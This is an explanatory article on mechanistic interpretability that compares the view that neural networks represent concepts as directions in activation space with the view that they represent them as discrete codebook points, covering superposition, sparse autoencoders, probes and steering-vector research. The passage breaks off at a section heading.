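# Features as points versus features as directions: how neural networks represent concepts

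## What it means for a network to represent a concept

An artificial neural network is a program that passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, until its output is useful. A language model, for example, is trained until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. Nobody specifies how the network should register that a text is about football, or in French, or sarcastic. But a network that predicts well responds to such properties, so its intermediate numbers must differ systematically when they are present. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks' inner workings as well as their behaviour, try to find out how these numbers differ.

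A feature is a property that a network represents. Researchers disagree about what form a feature takes in the network's activations. It may be a direction, with each input lying some distance along it, or it may be a fixed point, something like a code word, that is either in use or not. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) named these positions features-as-directions and features-as-points in an appendix that compares its method with rival methods.

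The word "feature" has no single agreed meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and tentatively favoured one. The simplest option is to use the word for the property being represented, and to treat neurons, directions and points as candidates for what represents it.

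### Activation vectors and latent space

A layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation. Suppose a layer has three neurons and outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) for the sentence "The goalkeeper saved the penalty". That list is the sentence's activation vector at this layer. It also gives the coordinates of a point in a room: 0.9 along the length, 0.1 across the width and 0.4 up from the floor. Every input has a point in this room, and the layer's latent space is the set of all points an activation vector could occupy. Real language models have far more dimensions (the larger of the two that Tamkin and colleagues trained has 1,024), but distances and angles work as they do in three.

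A direction in the room is an arrow from the origin, the corner where all the numbers are zero. After training, for example, the arrow (0.8, 0, 0.6) might be the direction for "this text is about football". The projection of an activation vector is how far it reaches along the arrow, and on the direction view this is the strength of the feature. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The goalkeeper sentence has a projection of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96. A sentence about a town council that mentions its stadium in passing might produce the vector (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), which has a projection of 0.30.

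### Inside a transformer layer

The transformer, the standard design for language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, liken this vector to a definition that ignores context. The vector then passes through the layers along the residual stream, which is a running total. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in.

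Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks do the computing. Attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens. For example, the starting vector for "bank" doesn't specify whether the word means a lender or the side of a river, but a head that finds "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text can resolve the ambiguity. An MLP block works on one token at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, applies a function that suppresses weak values, shrinks the result to the original length and adds it to the stream. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use "neuron" only for the units in the wide middle of this block, as is usual for transformers.

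A transformer layer has several latent spaces. In the middle of the MLP block, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the axes of that space from its other directions. The residual stream has no such special axes. If we rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the network would behave exactly as before, with entirely different axes. Anyone looking for features in the stream therefore has to find directions or points that no single axis identifies.

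### Neurons with several jobs

Early interpretability work looked at neurons one by one, sometimes successfully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that have no obvious connection. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

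A neuron can respond to two concepts even when the layer represents them separately. For example, in a layer with two neurons, football might have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and cooking the direction (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other, but the first neuron responds to both because the directions don't line up with the axes. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that concepts can spread over many units to Geoffrey Hinton's work of 1986.

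Superposition is the stronger claim that the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two, since researchers observe polysemantic neurons and superposition is one possible explanation for them. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, it kept all five, with their directions spread around the plane.

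Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calculates the readings for this arrangement, in which five directions form a regular pentagon with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the reading along either is 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, because part of each leaks into the other. This leakage is called interference. It does little harm when only one feature is present, because the network can filter out the readings of 0.31 or −0.81 along the other four directions. It can do serious harm when two features that are not neighbours are present, because each reads 0.19 while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition is useful only where features seldom occur together, and it works better in large spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

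If layers do store features this way, researchers need a tool to recover them, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small auxiliary network rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list, which often has many more directions than the vector has entries. Training penalises both errors in reproducing the original vector and the use of many directions. Researchers then infer what each direction represents from the texts that activate it most. Beckmann and Queloz note that it is disputed whether these directions are the network's own features, because some fail to generalise to new data and some may be statistical artefacts.

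Recent work has also questioned the move away from neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, and that its late layers had ordinary, fixable design problems. Cammarata, who took part in the original work on that network, now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on what counts as one function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In *Language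 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports contrary evidence. For 82% of the features it extracted, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and a sample of neurons was clearly harder to interpret than a sample of features. The two sets of findings could both be true, since a feature that combines several neurons with clear meanings will not closely match any one of them. The disagreement matters less than it seems to for whether features are directions or points, because a neuron is itself a direction along an axis, and a neuron with a single clear meaning can still be active to any degree.

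### Vector quantization

The basic operation of the point view is vector quantization, which is older than the debate. Engineers in signal processing developed it to compress data, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in its account of the codebook work. It replaces each incoming vector with the most similar one from a short list of fixed vectors. The fixed vectors are called codes, and the list is called a codebook.

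Suppose a layer replaces each activation vector with the nearest of four codes in the plane: A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1), C = (1, 4) and D = (4, 5). The vector (3, 2) is 2.24 from A, 1.41 from B, 2.83 from C and 3.16 from D, so the layer passes on B, or (4, 1). Later layers receive no information about how close the original vector was to each code. Because the layer has only four possible outputs, it can pass on at most two bits per vector, however finely the original numbers varied. A discrete bottleneck is a place in a network where information can pass only as a choice from a finite set of codes like this one.

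The rule divides the plane into four cells, one around each code, and replaces every vector in a cell with that cell's code. In the lower part of the plane, the border between A and B is at 2.5 on the horizontal axis, halfway between them. The vector (2.4, 1) therefore becomes A and (2.6, 1) becomes B, although the two are almost identical. The vector (5, 1) also becomes B, so it can no longer be distinguished from (2.6, 1), even though the two were far apart.

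*Theory and Experiments on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (Roy, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) shows that a common rule for training the codes is closely related to k-means, a standard method for finding clusters. K-means alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest code and moving each code to the average of the vectors assigned to it. If the vectors in B's cell are (3, 2), (4, 0) and (5, 1), their average is (4, 1), where B already is, so B doesn't move. Codes learned this way are centroids, the average positions of clusters.

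Tamkin and colleagues, however, measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the activation vector and each code, so the most similar code need not be the nearest. By that measure, (3, 2) goes to A, with a cosine of 0.98, and B ranks second to last. Length no longer affects the choice, and the cells become wedges that fan out from the origin. The method that gave features-as-points its name therefore selects its points by their direction.

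Product quantization cuts a vector into segments and gives each segment its own small codebook. With two segments and four codes per segment, it stores eight codes and can produce sixteen outputs.

### One formula for both views

The two views are easiest to compare when written the same way. Both describe an activation vector *a* as a sum over a learned list of vectors *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, each multiplied by a number:

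*a* ≈ *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*d*ₙ

| | Directions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What each *x*ᵢ can be | any real number, often only zero or above | 0 or 1 |
| How many are nonzero | usually few, with no fixed number | exactly *k* |
| Possible activation vectors | a continuum | a finite list |

If *d*₁ stands for football, *d*₂ for French and *d*₃ for regret, the direction view might represent a French match report with a wistful last line as 2.1*d*₁ + 0.9*d*₂ + 0.3*d*₃. The point view with *k* = 2 represents it as *d*₁ + *d*₂, which leaves out regret and doesn't record how strongly football is present. With *k* = 1, the formula reduces to plain vector quantization.

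Both views hold that features combine by addition, and both allow more features than the vector has dimensions, so both are compatible with superposition. They differ over whether each feature has a coefficient. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) states the usual form of the direction view, in which each feature has a vector and a separate coefficient for how strongly the input shows it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents a framing of the same "linear representation hypothesis" in which the activation is a plain sum of concept vectors, with no coefficients. Taken literally, this is the formula for the point view, but researchers normally use "linear representation hypothesis" for the direction view, so the term does not reliably show which view someone holds.

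The classic toy experiments also don't settle whether networks represent features by degree or only as present or absent. Elhage and colleagues generated their own data and gave each feature a random strength between 0 and 1 whenever it was present, so they assumed degrees from the start. The builders of a codebook network impose the opposite assumption by forcing every *x*ᵢ to be 0 or 1. How an ordinary network represents features when nobody has imposed either format is a separate empirical question.

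### Three meanings of "point"

Writers use "point" for three different things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

Tamkin and colleagues mean a fixed code that the layer adds to a sum. The code makes the same contribution whatever else is in the sum, so knowing one code reveals little about where the activation vector ends up. If *k* is 2 and similarity is measured by angle, the input (3, 2) from the example above selects A and D, and the output is their sum, (5, 6), which doesn't match any code. Training moves the codes so that the sums fall closer to the inputs.

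A point can also be an absolute location, such as a centroid. The whole activation vector then lies near that point, and it can't be near two well-separated points at once. Football texts in French therefore need a different location from football texts in English.

"Point" may also refer loosely to the region around a location, such as a cell of a codebook. What the activation vector represents then changes only when the vector crosses the region's border, however small the step.

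The direction view can also explain clusters. Beckmann and Queloz, who favour directions, describe a "cat" region in latent space, which they attribute to different cats all scoring high on furriness and pointy ears, so that their activation vectors end up close together. Clusters alone are therefore weak evidence for the point view. A better test is whether a vector's position within the cluster still affects later layers.

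## The case for directions

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers by December 2025 that used the term "linear representation hypothesis", the usual name for the direction view. Of these, 447 were from 2025. Many of the papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and never test it. The reasons for believing it start with how networks compute.

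### What a layer can read in one step

The multiply-and-add calculation that gives a projection is a dot product. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products, because each neuron takes the dot product of the incoming activation vector and its own weight vector. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular, which is why *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) describes weights as feature probes.

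If a layer represents football as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect football by having weights that point in that direction. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron couldn't do this in a single step if the layer stored football in a non-linear form. They also argue that layers naturally produce directions, because a neuron whose weights match a pattern gives a larger output the better the input fits that pattern. They expect directions to make learning more efficient too, because once later weights respond correctly to the football direction, they respond to it the same way whatever else the activation vector contains.

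Yes-or-no decisions involve directions too. Suppose a neuron becomes active when the dot product of its weight vector and the activation vector exceeds some threshold. In a plane, the vectors that exactly meet the threshold form a straight line, and in three dimensions they form a flat sheet. The only direction perpendicular to this boundary, up to sign, is that of the weight vector. So even a network that only had to tell football from everything else would have a football direction. The argument is strong, but it doesn't show that football comes in degrees, because the same direction would exist if all football texts sat in one tight cluster and all other texts in another.

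The direction view adds that distance along the direction carries information, either about how strongly the input shows the feature or about how likely the feature is to be present. Tamkin and colleagues grant this advantage but object that an observer can't tell which of the two a larger value means, and that one direction can hold several features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) mentions a further reason to expect directions. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a standard size, and rescaling doesn't change a vector's direction. But it does remove the vector's overall length, so a feature's strength is preserved only relative to whatever else the vector contains.

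### Two features in one plane

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish two ideas that were conflated in the argument so far. Linear representation means the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means a dot product can recover each weight. They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a plane.

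Let the cat direction be (1, 0) and the happy direction be (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees away. A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation vector 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). If the next layer reads each feature along its own direction, it gets 2.6 for cat and 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2 for happy. Both readings are too high, and the one for happy is more than double the true value. The error in each reading is the overlap between the directions, 0.6, times the strength of the other feature.

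The next layer can avoid the error by reading along different directions. For cat it can use (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the happy direction, and for happy it can use (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the cat direction. The readings are then 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, both correct. Feature directions can therefore overlap substantially and still be read accurately, as long as each read-out is close to perpendicular to the directions of the other features. The direction that adds a feature to the activation vector also need not be the direction that detects it.

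This remedy fails when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose the layer also stores "this is a question" along (0, 1). In the plane, no read-out for cat can be perpendicular to both the happy and question directions. If a text is a question at strength 1 and shows neither cat nor happy, the read-outs now give −0.75 for cat and 1.25 for happy.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs for later layers to read its features, if there are *m* features in total and at most *k* are present in any one input. If later layers could use any decoding method, a number proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) would be enough. If they have to use dot products, the layer needs more dimensions: a number proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and a much smaller number is not.

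The total number of features has little effect on the dimensions required on either count, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles log *m*. The number of features that occur together matters more, because doubling *k* roughly quadruples the dimensions that dot products require. Garg and colleagues also show that the lower limit still applies when every feature is simply present or absent and the network only has to classify inputs correctly, so capacity gives no reason to prefer features that vary in degree over features that don't.

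Guha tried to measure how much directions can overlap in real models, using the angles between the starting vectors of different tokens. Dozens of open models fell into two groups. In one, mostly smaller models, even unrelated tokens often had cosines above 0.2. In the other, mostly larger models, the cut-off was below 0.1. Directions in larger models tended to be closer to perpendicular, although more overlap would have made room for far more directions. However, the cut-off is a rule of thumb, and it is a hypothesis that the findings for token vectors extend to features in later layers.

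### From word arithmetic to probes

The earliest well-known evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that starting with the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". This suggests that gender has roughly the same direction for royalty as for ordinary people.

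The result is less consistent than its fame suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger and more varied one. Guha repeated the sum with the token vectors of a modern language model and found that "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens, but was not the nearest.

Researchers mostly use linear probes to study the later layers of a network. A linear probe is a dot product, usually with a constant added, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from activation vectors. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead predicted whether the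 piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer, so the network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours".

Anyone who fails to find a direction can therefore say that they looked for the wrong feature. That was true for Othello, but the hypothesis is hard to test when any failure can be explained this way.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. To show use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. Nanda and colleagues also did this by adding or subtracting the probe's directions, which changed the moves the model predicted.

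### A thousand concept vectors

Changing activations this way is called steering, and researchers usually do it with a difference of means. They collect texts that express a concept and texts that express its opposite, average the activation vectors of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Collecting matched texts takes a lot of work, so most studies covered only a few concepts.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write the texts. The team chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honest pursuit of a goal versus gaming the reward, and described each in a sentence. For each pair, the models wrote 1,000 stories per side, in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories began from the same setup so that they would differ in little except the concept. The roughly two million stories cost about $500.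 The team then extracted vectors from six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the vectors sorted new stories. AUROC is the probability that a random story expressing the concept scores higher than a random story expressing its opposite, so guessing gives 0.5. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC was already 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors built from different sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Good sorting is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found *the* direction for a concept. The direction was stable with the full data, where vectors from separate halves of the stories had a cosine above 0.99. When the researchers left one language out of the extraction and tested on it, the median AUROC was at least 0.997.

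The vectors also worked outside the invented stories. Scherbakov and colleagues searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for the texts that scored highest on each vector, and had another language model check them. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and at least 1,025 of the 1,036 had sixteen or more. The check covered only the top-scoring texts, so it doesn't measure how many examples the vectors missed. In the steering tests, a judge model rated answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, staying relevant and reading fluently. The combined score averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at the best layer and strength for each model, a clear effect but well short of full control.

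The breadth of these results is strong evidence that directions work for more than a few hand-picked concepts. But any two groups of vectors have a difference of means, even two tight clusters with nothing in between, so results on intermediate cases matter more for deciding between the point and direction views.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the method that Scherbakov and colleagues adapted. In one test, they gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain and changed only the number of milligrams, from safe doses to dangerous ones. The projections onto the emotion vectors varied with the dose.

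The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When they added the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity, its rating rose by 212 points on average. The "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each emotion's projection had predicted preferences before steering (r = 0.85). The Tylenol test shows that activations are graded, and the preference test shows that the vectors affect output. Together they make it plausible that the model uses intermediate degrees of activation, but they don't prove it, because the preference test used only one steering strength.

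### Some features or all of them

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The weak version holds that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong version holds that they represent all or the vast majority of features this way. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, considers the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false.

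Finding more successful vectors adds little support for the strong version, because researchers find them with tools that can only return directions. These tools would miss a feature in any other format. Smith also doubts that everything a network learns has to take the form of a feature. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he gives the example of a chess player who always moves knights correctly. The player need not have an internal representation of the rule. It could be implicit in many separate habits, in which case neither a direction nor a point would represent it.

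The distinction matters for AI safety. Elhage and colleagues proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether any of them is dangerous. This works only if the list can be complete and people can understand its entries, which Smith treats as a further assumption. A direction could be hard to understand if, for example, it counted steps in an internal calculation and corresponded to nothing in the text.

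In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since made it possible to test the strong version. They assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few entries from one fixed list of "atomic" directions. They prove that if the features also combine freely enough, the list is essentially unique, in the sense that any shorter list that still reproduces every vector must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs.

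They also derive the prediction that longer lists of features learned by sparse autoencoders should keep most of the features found in shorter lists and add rarer ones. Smith had worried that a long enough list might instead replace basic properties with combinations of them. Given shapes in three colours and three forms, it might contain nine entries such as "red circle" instead of the six basic properties.

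Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders to learn lists of 512 to 131,072 features from two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the lists of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five longer lists. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

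This is the best evidence so far that the learned directions are more than artefacts of the tool. It still falls short of establishing the strong version, because a stable list can leave out a great deal. The uniqueness proof also assumes that features vary in degree. If every strength were 0 or 1, each combination of features would produce only one activation vector, and the condition the proof relies on would fail.

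### Several claims under one name

Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version is hardly a scientific hypothesis because nothing could refute it. Its supporters can dismiss any counterexample by saying it wasn't one of the "some" features they meant. The strong version can be refuted, and Lee and colleagues think several studies have refuted it. One study found a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, and others found features that need more than one dimension.

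One proposal is to make each claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The feature is linearly represented there if some linear read-out predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. The answer can differ between features. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives, apparently because the latter pairs occur together less often in the training text. The layer also matters. The mathematical proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

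Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the word "direction" covers different mathematical objects. In the plane with cat and happy, suppose we double every horizontal coordinate and adjust the next layer's weights so that all its readings stay the same. The vector that adds cat changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), but the read-out for cat changes from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75). The cosine between them drops from 0.8 to 0.55, although the network's outputs are unchanged. Researchers who compare a probe with a steering vector by their angle, or who steer with a probe's weights, are therefore relying on a particular choice of coordinates.

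Yao and colleagues find the same conflation in a well-known study of how chat models refuse requests. The study used one difference-of-means vector in two ways. The researchers added it to the activations, where its length matters, and removed the activations' component along it, where only its orientation matters. Both interventions worked, and the study reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute the results but think they support two different claims.

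The table lists the four claims that Yao and colleagues separate, together with the claim about use from Lee and colleagues.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing the feature shifts the activation vector by the same amount in every context | Shifts that vary from one example to the next |
| Decoding | A dot product recovers the feature | No dot product reaches the stated accuracy |
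| Superposition | The activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a list | A systematic remainder that no such sum reproduces |
| Subspace | The feature occupies a line, or a flat region with a few dimensions | The feature changes when only the rest of the vector does |
| Use | Later layers act on the representation | Changing it leaves the output as it was |

### When steering fails

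Earlier work found that steering vectors, which use directions to control a model's behaviour, often succeed on average but have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun investigated why, using 36 behaviours and personality traits of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average difference between the model's activations for an answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't.

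Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way. This matters because differences of (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which resembles neither. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun then built vectors for the same behaviours from seven different prompt formats. These vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, which casts some doubt on the idea that each behaviour has one true direction.

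Braun concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. According to the thesis, steering may also fail because the right strength differs between prompts, or because the added vector pushes the activations into regions that later layers were never trained on. These would be failures of the method, and concepts could still be represented as directions.

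*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) attributes some steering failures to the choice of layer. Billa applied a model's final output step to its intermediate layers and recorded how often this gave the right next token. This score predicted how well steering would work across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent, which scored about 0.7, raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01.

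On this account, a concept can be absent from a layer, present in a form the output step can't yet use, or present in a form it can use. Simple steering works only in the last case. Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default, but in Gemma-2-2B, doing so had no effect on prompts whose answer was London. At a later layer, the same method changed the answers to Paris.

Billa's result makes steering more predictable, but it supports directions more narrowly than the correlations suggest. The score and the outcome both concern the same answer token, so some agreement is unsurprising. When Billa compared five more varied kinds of task, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. A low score is also ambiguous, because a concept could have a good direction that the output step doesn't use. All the tests used one-token answers, whereas Braun's failures concerned an assistant's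 general behaviour and personality.

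## The case for points

Tamkin and colleagues accept that earlier research supports directions, but they object that someone who has found a direction may still not know what the network represents with it. One direction can hold several features, the strength of an activation is ambiguous, and weak activations can carry information that nobody notices. They argue that a code avoids these problems because it has a fixed length and is either in the sum or not.

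This argument is about which format people can read, so it could hold even if ordinary networks use only directions. Tamkin and colleagues retrain networks to use codes, and acknowledge that they are then interpreting a new network, which often performs slightly worse than the original. Whether points also combine better into complex meanings is a separate question.

### Several features on one line

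Suppose a layer represents football with positive values along some direction and cooking with negative values. Later neurons can separate the two with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a football text at 2, a neuron with a weight of 1 outputs 2 and a neuron with a weight of −1 outputs 0. For a cooking text at −2, the outputs are swapped. This works only if the two features never occur together, because a text with equal amounts of both would end up at zero, like a text with neither.

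Real neurons use both signs. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, so it can be positive or negative. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Shone and Dunlap describe a "John" neuron that adds the name when its activation is negative, which reverses the neuron's output vector.

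This is why Cammarata counts "neuron poles", two per neuron, when estimating that 90% have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. If a neuron's two poles often do different things, the share of whole neurons with a single job must be lower than 90%. The share of neurons in which each pole has one main job could also be as low as 80%, if the other 10% of poles all belong to different neurons.

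Supporters of directions can treat each half of the line as a separate direction, which removes the ambiguity of the two signs but makes the list of features longer. Sparse autoencoders usually do this already. As *AbsTopK* (2025) notes, a standard type of autoencoder includes a ReLU that keeps every strength at zero or above, so football and cooking would need separate entries in its list.

Several features on the same half of the line are harder to deal with. Tamkin and colleagues give the example softmax(*x*, 2*x* − 1, 5*x* − 7), where *x* is the distance along a direction. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and gives the largest score the largest probability.

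| *x* | The three scores | Largest | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −4.5 | first | 62% |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 0.5 | second | 55% |
| 3 | 3, 5, 8 | third | 95% |

The first two scores, *x* and 2*x* − 1, are equal at *x* = 1. The second and third, 2*x* − 1 and 5*x* − 7, are equal at *x* = 2. The network can therefore distinguish low, medium and high values of *x*, although all three lie along one direction. A fourth score of 10*x* − 22 would be the highest above *x* = 3, and further scores could divide the line into as many intervals as we like.

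However, low, medium and high could be three degrees of one feature, as the direction view expects. The example is an objection only if the intervals stand for unrelated things, such as football below 1, cooking from 1 to 2 and law above 2. That arrangement would be awkward because the network couldn't represent football and law at once, and interference of 0.5 from another feature would turn a football text at 0.8 into a cooking text. A single neuron with a threshold also couldn't pick out cooking, because it responds to everything on one side of the threshold. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks with several layers can use non-linear formats but expect them to be inefficient. They add that even these formats can be seen as linear ones with "more exotic features". Like the Othello result, this makes the direction view hard to test.

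Some networks learn to store several things at different distances along the same directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep their whole memory in a single vector. The smallest ones, whose vectors had 48 or 64 numbers, stored the symbol at each position in the sequence at a different scale.

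A toy version stores a sequence of two symbols as one number. It represents A as +1 and B as −1, multiplies the second symbol's value by 0.1, and adds the two. AA is then stored as 1.1, AB as 0.9, BA as −0.9 and BB as −1.1. The sign of the stored number gives the first symbol, and after subtracting that symbol's value, the sign of the remainder gives the second.

The researchers tested this explanation by trying to swap one stored symbol for another. In the smallest networks, swaps that took the scale into account worked in 83% and 87% of cases, while swaps that assumed a separate set of directions for each position almost never worked. In the two largest networks, with 512 and 1,024 numbers, swaps that assumed separate directions worked in at least 91% of cases. Networks seem to use separate directions when they have room for them.

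This result counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, although it comes from small recurrent networks, not transformers. But it doesn't favour points, because these networks store information in strengths, which a code lacks.

### What an activation of 0.52 means

Tamkin and colleagues ask whether a feature is present if its activation is 0.52, or if its activation is higher than on 90% of inputs. We can't tell from the percentile unless we know how common the feature is. If only 1% of texts are about football, at most one in ten of the texts in the top 10% can be about football, however well the direction sorts them, but if half of all texts are, a text in the top 10% very probably is. The raw number isn't enough either, because its effect depends on the weight it is multiplied by. An activation of 0.52 with a weight of 10 adds 5.2 to the next neuron's input, whereas an activation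 of 3 with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.3.

A score along a direction also doesn't separate how strong a feature is from how likely it is to be present. "The soup could have been warmer" is definitely a mild complaint, while "Well, that was quite a meal" might be praise or a furious complaint. Both could plausibly score 0.52 on a direction for complaints.

Beckmann and Queloz's partial answer is that the meaning of a larger value depends on the property. For properties that come in degrees, such as sadness, a larger value can mean more of the property. For particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, it reflects how strongly the network represents the thing or how much evidence it has for it. This doesn't help with complaints, because a complaint can be mild and the evidence that it is a complaint can also be weak.

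A weak activation may also mean that the input is about something related. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Such a text need not be even slightly about the *Titanic*, and the weak activation need not represent uncertainty about whether it is.

This ambiguity is a problem for an observer who looks at one direction and doesn't know which others matter, but it may not affect the network's predictions. To predict what follows the two restaurant reviews, the network should process them differently, and if it does, their activation vectors must differ along some other direction.

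With codes, an observer can at least see whether the network selected a code. But a codebook layer always selects the *k* most similar codes, even if none is very similar. If *k* is 8, a code with a cosine similarity of 0.2 is active when only seven codes fit better, while a code with a similarity of 0.4 is inactive when eight fit better. An active code therefore doesn't clearly show that its concept is present. It also doesn't distinguish a mild complaint from a possible furious one. Using codes removes the ambiguous number that a direction gives but doesn't supply the missing information, which is a loss for concepts that come in degrees.

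### Information in weak activations

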